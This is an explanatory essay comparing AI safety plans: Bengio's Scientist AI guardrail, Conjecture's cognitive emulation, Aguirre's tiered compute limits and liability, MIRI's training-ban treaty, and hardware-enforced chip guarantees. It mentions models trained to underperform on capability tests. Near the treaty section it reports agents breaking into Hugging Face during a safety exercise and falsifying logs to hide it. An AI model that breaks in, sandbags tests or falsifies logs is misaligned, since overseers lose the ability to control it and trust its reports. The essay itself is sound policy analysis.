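Even a safe design with no drawbacks for its users might arrive too late to affect the decisions that matter. Bengio expects the safe agent to take "more years than months", while Wiblin expects companies to hand AI research over to AI as soon as they can. Wiblin worries that they may be moving too fast even to notice good results from LawZero. Bengio shares this worry, but hopes that strong evidence will get their attention and that public concern will add pressure through regulation and liability.

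The guardrail is supposed to give developers more time to build the agent. An early version, adapted from an existing model, could be ready much sooner, though it would not meet the conditions for the mathematical guarantee. Bengio said that adding it to companies' monitors would reduce the risks somewhat and so allow more time for the better version. But a guardrail can reduce the danger each month without slowing anyone down. Rivals would keep improving their agents, and might release more powerful ones because they trusted the guardrail.

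Wiblin made the case for working on ordinary methods instead. If the current path has a 50% chance of disaster and fixing its worst faults would reduce that to 10%, removing the last ten percentage points would be worth only a quarter as much as removing the first forty. If Scientist AI could remove all ten points but had only a one in five chance of being ready in time, it would reduce the risk by two points on average. Bengio replied that people should try both approaches, since his would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. That seems right. Reducing the risk of a global disaster by two percentage points would be well worth a few billion dollars, but it would be a poor reason to let everyone else carry on as before.

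### The evidence so far

The case for equal capability is still mostly theoretical. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue for it separately from safety and rely on further premises. One is that the system can learn to tell claims from facts in areas where the truth is easy to check, such as mathematics and computer code, and then apply this to subjects such as politics and psychology. They describe this as a hypothesis to test. They also specify what the data-processing system must do, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

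Bengio told Wiblin that if the distinction did not carry over well, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. This is better than false confidence, but a guardrail with such uncertain predictions about human affairs would block many harmless actions, and an agent relying on them would often do nothing. Many of the jobs that companies want to give to agents involve customers, colleagues or markets, so the system could be less useful where demand is greatest.

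The mathematics of the safety case covers only the Predictor, though Bengio said in April that he could extend it to agents built on the Predictor. Such an agent would do the most to reduce the need to restrain other people's agents, but its safety case is weaker than the Predictor's until the extension has had similar scrutiny.

In April, most of the experiments that would test capability were still only planned. LawZero intended to train small models from scratch, with fewer than ten billion parameters, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. It also planned to take a larger existing model and continue its training with the new objective. Bengio hoped that honesty would improve as this training went on, without a loss of capability. Continuing to train an existing model is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee holds only for models trained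 from scratch.

Bengio said that most of the open-weight models LawZero tried (models whose weights anyone can download) did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything at all. He suspected that their developers had tuned them too closely to the tests. This makes a safety tax hard to measure. Suppose a model scores 70 before training on the new objective and 61 afterwards, while a second copy scores 62 after the same amount of ordinary training. The new objective then accounts for only one of the nine points lost. A convincing experiment would need a comparison like this, along with tests that the original developers had never seen.

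Good results from small models can show that the method works, but not that it will keep up with the best agents when scaled up to many times the size. When Wiblin asked whether there is a trade-off between capability and safety, Bengio said, "I don't think there really is, but we have to build it."

### Who would pay for it

LawZero cannot build the finished agent by itself. TRT World reported that it started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. By April 2026, Bengio said, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more. He expected the total to reach hundreds of millions of dollars "pretty soon". Wiblin compared this with competitors that have $100 billion. LawZero's $35 million is 0.035% of that, and $300 million would be 0.3%.

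The gap in computing power is similarly wide. Bengio said the safe agent would need about as much as the most advanced models, an amount "my little nonprofit" could not provide. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has at least 40 times as many weights as the models LawZero planned to train from scratch.

LawZero therefore plans to show that the method works on a small scale, then persuade companies, governments or donors to spend the billions that a full-scale model would cost. The plan can't reduce the need to restrain anyone until someone with far more money decides to build that model.

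Wiblin suggested approaching a company that was losing the current race, because it would have less to lose by trying a different method. Bengio found this plausible but preferred a coalition of countries. He cited Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's argument that middle powers must work together if they want a say. Such countries would struggle to beat the leading companies using the companies' own methods, but a safer method might let them overtake those companies, or at least give them something to bargain with.

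### Who would control it

The choice of partner matters because an honest AI can still help a dictator. Bengio told Wiblin that a worldwide dictatorship built on AI is now probably more likely than a loss of control, since he sees a technical way to prevent the latter. His guarantee is about what an AI does of its own accord, so it does not stop the owners from using accurate predictions to find their opponents, or from setting the guardrail to protect only themselves.

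LawZero relies partly on its board to address the risk of misuse. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) names the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Maria Eitel and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar among the prominent figures who oversee or advise LawZero alongside Bengio. According to Infobae, Bengio told Fortune that even a safe method could be misused, so LawZero had brought together people with experience in human rights and democratic values. They can influence whom LawZero works with and what it releases, but they would have much less influence over a company that used the published theory to build its own version.

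Bengio proposes a treaty in which states promise to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. The treaty would need verification that works even between countries that distrust each other, and he wants governments to fund more research on such verification. He would start with democracies and eventually include the whole world. He argues that if ten governments were in charge, one bad member could not take complete power.

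Wiblin replied that ten or twenty governments might together oppress everyone else, or that one might seize control of the project later. Their leaders might also use it against their own citizens. A company might be less dangerous, he said, because companies don't yet have armies. Bengio proposed a clear agreement on the coalition's mission and each member's commitments. But such an agreement works only if the governments are willing to keep it, and a coalition that had overtaken everyone else would face little outside pressure to keep its commitments.

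Despite the prospect of a safe agent, Bengio now wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview from shortly after Anthropic became a public company.

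## Why do some of these plans ask for legal limits first?

Bengio wants companies to stop, but he also hopes to build a safe agent good enough that most would choose it anyway. Cognitive emulation and the Tool AI proposed by the physicist Anthony Aguirre are deliberately weaker than the strongest possible systems, so neither can count on winning in unrestricted competition. Aguirre made legal limits central to his plan. Conjecture first presented cognitive emulation as a technical proposal, but its founders soon campaigned for limits as well.

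### A slower design with a deadline

In February 2023, Conjecture hoped to end the acute risk period "before the first AGI is deployed". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Conjecture admitted that its path was slower, so it could finish first only if something delayed its rivals, but in its post it did not ask anyone to delay them.

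Conjecture wrote that it was withholding most of the technical details because most other developers were racing to build AGI. One reader complained that the rest was a wish rather than a research agenda. Another asked why anyone would withhold a method for controlling AI. Secrecy makes sense if the details would help a rival build a stronger system without the controls, but it also prevents careful rivals from adopting the design.

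The post also explained that ordinary laws would fail to control AGI because they depend on limits to what people can do. The police can tolerate some undetected fraud, for example, partly because a fraudster can telephone only so many victims in a day. Conjecture therefore wanted to keep AI in the human range. The post said that the design would limit a system, but a footnote corrects this to say that it would "allow the user to limit" the system, so somebody would still have to make sure that users did.

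Readers doubted that human limits were enough. One observed that the companies racing to build dangerous AI are run by humans under existing laws. Another argued that one emulation running at human speed is worth about as much as one new employee. A thousand emulations, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, would do a million person-years of thinking every year, and society has never governed anything like that. Conjecture needed enough emulations to speed up alignment research dramatically, but few and slow enough that the comparison with humans was still reassuring.

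### Would anyone choose it?

One reader asked whether cognitive emulation could compete with end-to-end deep learning, in which a large network learns a whole task from data, and whether users would prefer it if it could. The reader also asked whether, if it couldn't compete, the plan depended on lawmakers banning end-to-end systems.

Another reader expected human-like AI of this kind to take 10 to 15 years, and mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. Finishing the human-like AI in two or three years might take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars. This reader liked the approach but thought somebody had to secure more time for it.

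Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) gives part of the answer. It says these systems would be less powerful than superintelligence and that "this is the point". They would compete on reliability instead. Conjecture would build them from small modules that automate steps of human reasoning, use language models sparingly, and keep a person involved. Users could read and edit the steps. If the software misread invoices, an accountant could find and correct the faulty step, whereas a black-box model might give only a wrong total.

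Some businesses would probably pay for that, but a company that wants superintelligence will not give it up for more reliable accounting software. The introduction does not explain what should happen to that company. Conjecture also expected its design to replace the risk of misaligned AI with the risk of misuse, so somebody would have to police its users even if the product succeeded.

One reader thought the human limit could itself become law because it is easy to state. Under such a law, an AI may do only what an employer could pay an employee to do. This rule is simpler than most proposed definitions of dangerous AI, but a court would still have to decide whether "an employee" could mean ten thousand employees working at once.

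### From emulation to a ban

Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture and was its chief executive, called for restraint in AI development while the company was working on cognitive emulation. In March 2023, a month after the first post on cognitive emulation, he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. By the first AI Safety Summit that November, he was working with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence, to persuade governments to pause AGI development.

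*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Gabriel Alfour (another of Conjecture's founders) and colleagues, makes a longer case for action. It argues that large technology companies and now governments are backing a race to build AI smarter than humans, and that winning it would be ["game over"](Leahy and colleagues) because nobody knows how to control such AI.

If they are right, a limit has to be in place before the AI is built, because developers cannot promise to solve the control problem on schedule. They advise readers on civics, communications and coordination. They told one commenter that at the last minute they had cut a closing section on how these efforts would together prevent extinction.

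*A Narrow Path*, another policy plan from this circle, is more specific about institutions. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes it as a plan for categorical prohibitions, with a single international body carrying out all frontier development. In 2023, Conjecture's emulations were supposed to come first and help end the danger, whereas *A Narrow Path* starts with prohibitions. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

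According to Wikipedia, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. This appears to leave cognitive emulation without the company that proposed it. The announcement is not evidence that the design failed, and it does not show whether users would have chosen it.

In Modern CTO's interview *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, Leahy now argues that the safest course may be to ban superintelligence outright. He also objects that dating apps and social media changed how people meet and talk without the public's consent, and he thinks AI companies are doing the same on a larger scale. This argument for a ban would apply even if the technical problem were solved, because a company with a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still impose it on everyone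 else.

### Where three properties meet

According to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its *Appendixes* define each property. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long or complex real-world tasks with little human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

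A trading bot is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre does not count it as strongly autonomous or intelligent. AlphaFold is brilliant at one task and takes no actions. His proposed rules become stricter as the properties combine:

| Tier | Which systems it covers | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Possibly an approved safety case before release |
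| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration before training, then an approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval before training, then a guaranteed bound on the risk of major harm and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Any system above the limits on computing power | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limits |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The only outright ban in the table is on computing power above a set limit. Below that limit, a developer could legally build AGI if it could guarantee that the risk was small enough. Guaranteed safe AI is supposed to make such a guarantee possible.

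Bengio and colleagues also name three ingredients of danger, but they list goals where Aguirre lists generality. Aguirre's version is probably easier to turn into law, because an inspector can more easily test how many kinds of task a system performs than whether it has goals.

The third tier may already cover products that people use. An agent that can rebuild a 16,000-line scientific toolkit, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the test Ammann cites, looks strong in all three properties. If so, governments would have to make companies certify or withdraw popular software, which is much harder than stopping a product with no customers. Keep the Future Human warns about this difficulty and recommends stopping dangerous systems before anyone develops them.

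### The AI that would stay legal

Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he includes passive systems that answer questions, narrow systems with superhuman skills, and general systems that stay at about human level. Developers could also combine components into a more capable system, as long as people could understand and control it. He cites Drexler's services and Dalrymple's earlier work as models for this.

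Aguirre thinks that people "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AGI. AlphaFold, for instance, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth even if nobody trained a larger one. Aguirre admits that some cures for disease would arrive later, which he considers a real loss. But society can still build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and it may not get a second attempt if it rushes.

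Aguirre expects even Tool AI to displace many workers and make scams and manipulation easier. He also wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models to the public, because users can remove the safeguards. He gives "a clear…maybe" as his answer to whether people could manage all this.

A more basic problem, described in a footnote, is that increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, so it may be hard to keep a very general and intelligent system from becoming autonomous. Aguirre suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make a tool safer but less useful to managers who pay for advice, because they usually want to know what to do.

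Aguirre's proposal lets a developer claim lighter liability for a "passive" system, but only if the system would remain largely unable to act even after modest modification. A court might refuse to treat Scientist AI as passive, even if the system had no goals of its own, because it is a predictor and predictors are easy to turn into agents.

### Making the safer choice cheaper

Aguirre proposes two initial limits on computation. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into producing an AI's output, including its training, and no AI could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation. A computer running at the second limit would reach the first in about 116 days. No system had reached the first limit when Aguirre wrote.

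Besides stopping the largest projects, these limits would change developers' incentives. Modular systems, which are built from understandable parts, take more engineering than one enormous network, so a developer with unlimited computing power has little reason to build them. Keep the Future Human argues that limits on computation would make the safer path the more practical one. Suppose an enormous network scores 100 on some measure of usefulness and a modular system scores 75. If the limit cuts the network's score to 70 but the modular system's only to 72, the modular system becomes the better product.

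The modular system gets this advantage only if its parts take little compute to train. Aguirre would count the training of every network that contributes to an answer, including any large model used to train a smaller one. Ten networks that each took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would together use twice the limit.

Liability would also change the calculation. For systems strong in all three properties, Aguirre wants *strict* liability, which means victims do not have to prove the developer was at fault. It would also be *joint and several*, so everyone responsible for the system shares it and has to settle among themselves who pays. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Systems that are weak, narrow, passive or provably safe could return to ordinary liability.

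Suppose an agent would earn a company £300 million more than a passive tool, but has a 1% chance of causing £50 billion of damage. Under strict liability, the company would pay £500 million on average, so it would do better with the tool. If victims had to prove fault and could do so in only one case in ten, the expected cost would fall to £50 million and the company would choose the agent.

Liability works for damage a company can afford. A firm worth £100 billion has no more to lose from destroying £10 trillion than from destroying £100 billion. *Keep the Future Human* accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters, and treats it as something governments can introduce quickly while they prepare regulation, which takes longer. The European Union took about three and a half years to bring its AI Act from proposal into effect.

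### What has to come first

Aguirre's plan first requires enough people to believe that AGI would take power from its makers rather than give it to them. Campaigners might convince them, or a disaster caused by an AI might. The United States and China must then each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

Keep the Future Human gives an example in which the US government first asks companies to stop training runs above the limit. Within about a year, it would require companies to register large runs and chip makers to add controls. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Legislatures could clarify liability at any point.

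These limits require little new AI research, since many forms of Tool AI already exist. Mathematical guarantees can come later, and the international agency could raise the limit on computation if developers learned to prove that larger systems were safe. In Aguirre's plan, proofs could therefore help to end a prohibition already in force, whereas in Safeguarded AI's original plan they were supposed to make an agreement attractive.

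The American government would tell other countries that it might lift its first pause if they refused to take similar steps. This is a sensible way to begin in a stag hunt, because a country that stops for six months risks much less than one that stops for ten years. But a rival that expects the pause to be short may wait for it to end or use the time to catch up.

### If the limits fail

Limits on computation could fail gradually even if everyone obeyed them. Keep the Future Human cites research in which the computation needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed the same trend, after five years developers could do with 10²⁵ FLOP what had once taken 10²⁷. The agency would have to cut the limit a hundredfold to hold capabilities steady.

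Computing power also gets cheaper, by about 30% a year on Aguirre's figures. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of training a given system from $1 billion to about $1.7 million in five years. By then an agency would have to watch thousands of firms and universities rather than a few giant companies. Aguirre acknowledges that the limits will become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, but he thinks the extra time would put society in a much better position.

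These plans ask for limits first partly because they expect an early failure to do more harm. In the *Keep the Future Human* chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre compares AGI to a new species more capable than humans and warns that society is not ready for it. Leahy and colleagues go further and expect humanity to lose control for good. Neither plan relies on a safer design to rescue people at that stage. Aguirre wants governments to pay for verified software and other defences, much as ARIA now does, but to support the limits rather than replace them.

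### Does a ban need a new kind of AI?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see little point in inventing a new architecture, because safety seems to depend on a ban on dangerous agents. If every country enforces the ban, people will be safe from those agents whether they use Scientist AI, cognitive emulation or ordinary software. If one country secretly builds a superintelligence, everyone else's safe systems may not be able to stop it.

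The usual reply, which Bengio and colleagues share, is that a useful alternative makes a ban easier to accept. It can also make a ban easier to keep. A government considering whether to cheat will compare what it would gain with what it might lose. If G is the gain from cheating, P the penalty and d the chance of getting caught, cheating does not pay when

d × P > G

In the toy example, a country that values Scientist AI at 60 gains 100 by cheating if it doesn't have Scientist AI, and 50 if it does. If the penalty is 125, inspectors need more than an 80% chance of catching the country to deter cheating in the first case, but only a little over 40% in the second. A good alternative can therefore make an imperfect inspection system adequate.

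The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies partly on a bargain in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear technology. Keep the Future Human proposes a similar arrangement, with technical support for countries that join its agreement and restrictions on chip exports to those that do not.

This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it justifies a new architecture only if that architecture is better than existing tools. If Aguirre is right that existing AI could support decades of growth, governments could offer much of the bargain without waiting for a new design from LawZero or anyone else. Only the value the new design adds, perhaps 10 of the 60 in the toy example, would count in its favour.

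A more useful alternative can also make cheating faster. North Korea ran a nuclear reactor while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country with excellent Tool AI would already have the chips, the engineers and most of the software needed to build an agent, and might need only weeks to finish one. Inspectors would have less time to notice, so the alternative would lower d as well as G.

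A new architecture could help most by making that last step difficult, or at least visible. Someone can take a general language model that answers questions and later run it as an agent, so an inspector learns little from seeing it behave well. If cognitive emulation had worked as Conjecture hoped, an inspector could have read the system's reasoning and seen where somebody had removed the limits. Scientist AI would help inspectors less, because it is so easy to convert into an agent.

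## Could limits on AI agents be defined and enforced?

A rule against "dangerous agents" is too vague for inspectors to check. Agency is a matter of degree, and users can add it to a model after its release. A rule therefore has to limit something that officials can measure or observe, such as the computation used to train a model, how much the model can do by itself in tests, or what people use it for.

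### One model under three rules

Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training a model with 100 billion parameters to answer questions about engineering and business. The model takes one question at a time and cannot open a file or send a message. A haulage firm then writes a short program that turns the model's answers into commands, runs them on the firm's computers, and returns the results to the model with a request for the next step. The firm now has an agent that buys parts and redirects lorries, although nobody has retrained the model.

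A limit on training compute would not capture this change. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the model is legal both before and after the firm connects it, while under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP it was illegal to train in the first place. Adding the computation that the agent uses at work would barely change the total. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a job of ten million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 25-millionth of the training total. Regulators still like compute limits because they can count training compute before a dangerous model exists.

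A limit on measured autonomy comes closer to the real concern. A regulator might set the model tasks of a hundred steps and require a licence if it finishes more than half of them. But the result depends on the software around the model. Without tools, the model finishes none of the tasks. If it runs in a simple loop and has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it finishes about 37% and needs no licence. Now suppose the haulage firm adds a few lines of code, which the regulator never sees, to detect a failed step and try it once more. If the two attempts fail independently, the chance of failing a step drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the agent finishes about 99% of its tasks, which puts it over the limit.

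The regulator could instead follow Aguirre and judge a model by what someone could easily turn it into. The rule would then cover almost every capable model, and testers would have to guess what customers will later build with it. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the test.

A rule about how a model is used would apply directly to the haulage firm. A law could require a person to approve every purchase over £10,000 while leaving the firm free to ask the model for advice. But officials would have to watch everyone who has the model, rather than the few companies that can train one, and would often learn of a violation only after the harm. The approvals could also become a formality, much as human code review faded at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

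| What the rule limits | When officials can check | Effect on the haulage firm | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before and during training | None, if the model was legal | Added tools and more efficient training |
| Measured autonomy | Before release | None, if the model passed its test | Agents that customers build later |
| Permitted uses | Once somebody is using the model | A person must approve some actions | Users who hide what they are doing |

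A government could combine all three rules. But once people can download a model, only the rule about uses still has any force, and the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are the least likely to obey it. This is a strong reason to regulate training, even though training compute is the worst measure of agency.

### A treaty that limits training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, has a team working on such limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones.

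The ban starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above that threshold, so the treaty would prohibit training it again. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

Enforcement would begin with AI chips. Members would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored chips to check whether owners were training new models or only running old ones.

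A rough calculation shows why 16 is a reasonable number. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the 10²² threshold in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule but would struggle to break the ban.

As with Aguirre's limits, better training methods would erode this margin. If methods improved threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after four years the same 16 chips could complete in 18 days a training run that once took four years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues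 dislike restricting research but consider it necessary.

States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure, while those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If an outsider still worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to stop it. This is the harshest part of the plan, and probably necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

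The haulage firm could keep its agent under this treaty, because Scher and colleagues want people to go on using existing AI. They focus on training because policing how people run models would require more invasive measures, so they insist on stopping before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. By late 2026, someone may already have trained one. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. If such models are already too dangerous to leave in general use, the treaty would also have to police how people run them, which it was designed to avoid.

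The treaty would also restrict the safer designs. Training one of LawZero's small models, with say eight billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text, would take about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require approval. Inspectors would check that LawZero used only approved methods, which would be awkward because its purpose is to test a new one. The full-scale Scientist AI would need about as much computation as the most advanced models, far above the threshold for the ban. The coalition could approve LawZero's method, since it wants to keep the research limits narrow, and it might eventually lift the ban for a jointly monitored project. Until then, the treaty would restrain Scientist AI's rivals, as the plan requires, but would also prevent anyone from building Scientist AI at full scale.

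Scher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the treaty. A country might run a secret project, or withdraw from the treaty openly and use the chips it already has. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and governments could abuse the treaty's surveillance powers. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it now, but they believe the political will does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

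### Chips that enforce the rules

Inspections are slow, and states dislike letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. Machines could instead enforce limits by checking proofs, at least on hardware built to require them. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes such hardware, which would run only programs with a proof that they comply with the rules.

Dalrymple's idea of a small secure processor on every AI chip is similar. ARIA commissioned three reports on a fuller version called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a *guarantee processor* that sits between an AI chip and everything outside it. It monitors the data and instructions passing in each direction and can sign statements about them with a secret key. By combining records from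 thousands of chips, the processors could certify that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without revealing the exact figure.

The processor could also enforce a rule by blocking computations that break it. The chip's owner might set the rules, or a group of states might have to approve them jointly. A sealed enclosure would surround both processors, and opening it would erase the key and perhaps destroy the chip. The chip would stop working unless its owner regularly installed an approved update, for example every three months.

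A guarantee processor could stop a company from training an illegal model, but it would have trouble detecting the haulage firm's agent. The firm's program can run on an ordinary computer, so the AI chip only receives questions and produces answers, as it would for a person. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. If someone uses a model to search for software vulnerabilities, the chip cannot detect whether they mean to fix them or exploit them.

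The chips could do more to limit copying. Petrie and colleagues describe *controlled deployment*, in which the developer encrypts a model so that it runs only on approved chips with specified safeguards attached. A government could require Scientist AI, or some other guardrail, as one of those safeguards. The haulage firm could still build its agent, but it could not run the model without the guardrail. This would help with the two hardest parts of the guardrail plan, which are persuading owners to install a guardrail and making sure they leave it on.

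It would work only for models that had never leaked. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If n of them contain a secret flaw, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a thousand chips are flawed, enough for a serious training run, inspectors who randomly sample one chip in a thousand have about a 63% chance of picking at least one flawed chip. But a thief may need only one flawed chip to extract a finished model, and inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking it. Other safeguards, such as sending chips to customers at random and watching the factories, would have to deal with the flawed chips that sampling misses.

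### What exists and what is still a design

Companies already sell some of the parts, mainly because customers want to protect their data. Nvidia's chips offer *confidential computing*, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets the chip prove which software it is running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses building the guarantees into new chips, adding them to existing hardware, or changing only the firmware or software.

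| Part of the system | State of development |
|---|---|
| Encryption and proof of which software is running | On sale, though in early 2025 it did not yet cover work spread across several AI chips |
| Open-source security processors | Several designs exist, for other purposes |
| Checks on where chips are | Nvidia is beginning to require them of some overseas cloud providers |
| Guarantee processor that enforces rules on AI chips | Design on paper |
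| Enclosure that can resist a determined state | Design on paper |
| Certificates for large training runs | Research proposal |
| International registry and factory inspections | Proposal that needs an agreement |

*Scaling Trust*, ARIA's plan for another of its programmes, considers secure hardware practical today but weaker than the best cryptography, which is still too slow for many uses. It recommends today's hardware for low-stakes interactions. The stakes of a treaty to prevent superintelligence would be far higher.

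Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect a very secure one to take several years. States would also have to trust it, and Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor. Every AI chip would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. Each side would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure, which might be one side's box inside the other's.

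### Installing the tools before they can bind

Hardware can't enforce limits on AI agents until it is installed in the relevant data centres. In Dalrymple's stag hunt model, a player must be about 57% confident that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself, and chips that revealed a broken promise could provide that confidence. But the United States can't use such chips to verify China's restraint until Chinese data centres have them, and vice versa. The two countries must therefore coordinate on making the chips, buying them and opening the factories to inspection before they can use them to solve their coordination problem.

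This earlier problem is easier because it requires giving up less. In Dalrymple's model, waiting ten years loses about a third of AI's value. Aarne and Petrie hope the security measures would add only a small amount, such as 5% or 10%, to the price of a chip. If a government installed them and its rival then failed to do its part, the government would have wasted some money but would still have its AI industry, provided it had not already given other states control over the rules.

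Old chips that lack guarantee processors make enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip included a guarantee processor, only an eighth of the total would lack one after three years, but the number of old chips would not have fallen. Someone would still have to find them and retrofit, monitor or retire them.

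Petrie and colleagues hope self-interest can start the process. Companies want to prevent rivals from stealing their models, and the United States wants to know where its exported chips go. The hardware might therefore begin as good commercial practice, become a condition for exports, and be common in data centres before it is needed for a treaty. An alarming incident could then prompt governments to adapt a system that already works.

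Part of this is happening. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced its location checks during a scandal over chip sales to China, and that Congress is considering several chip-control bills for the annual defence act. But these measures are meant to keep advanced chips away from China, so they give Beijing little reason to trust the hardware. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy while it develops its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese companies fill their data centres with Chinese chips, the US cannot use export rules to put a guarantee processor in them.

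Once the tools were in place, an agreement might be fairly stable. Petrie and colleagues calculate that members would stay if a cheat had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncoordinated race had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A simplified version, in which losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, shows where these numbers come from. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, cheating is worth

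0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is almost exactly break-even. If the believed risk of catastrophe rises to 20%, cheating is worth only 0.90. If inspectors are slow and the cheat's chance of winning rises to 90%, with the risk still at 10%, cheating is worth about 1.22 and the agreement is in trouble. The calculation is about leaving an agreement, so it says little about how to reach one. Even then, as Petrie and colleagues accept, a state with its own chip factories could eventually withdraw by making chips without the device.

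### The law in December 2026

Existing laws are much less ambitious. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The haulage firm's model is above this threshold, so the company that trained it would have these duties. Regulators can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based partly on its autonomy and the tools it can use. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule about agency in general-purpose models, but it gives developers more duties rather than limiting how agentic a model can be. The Act will also require human oversight of AI in certain high-risk uses, such as hiring.

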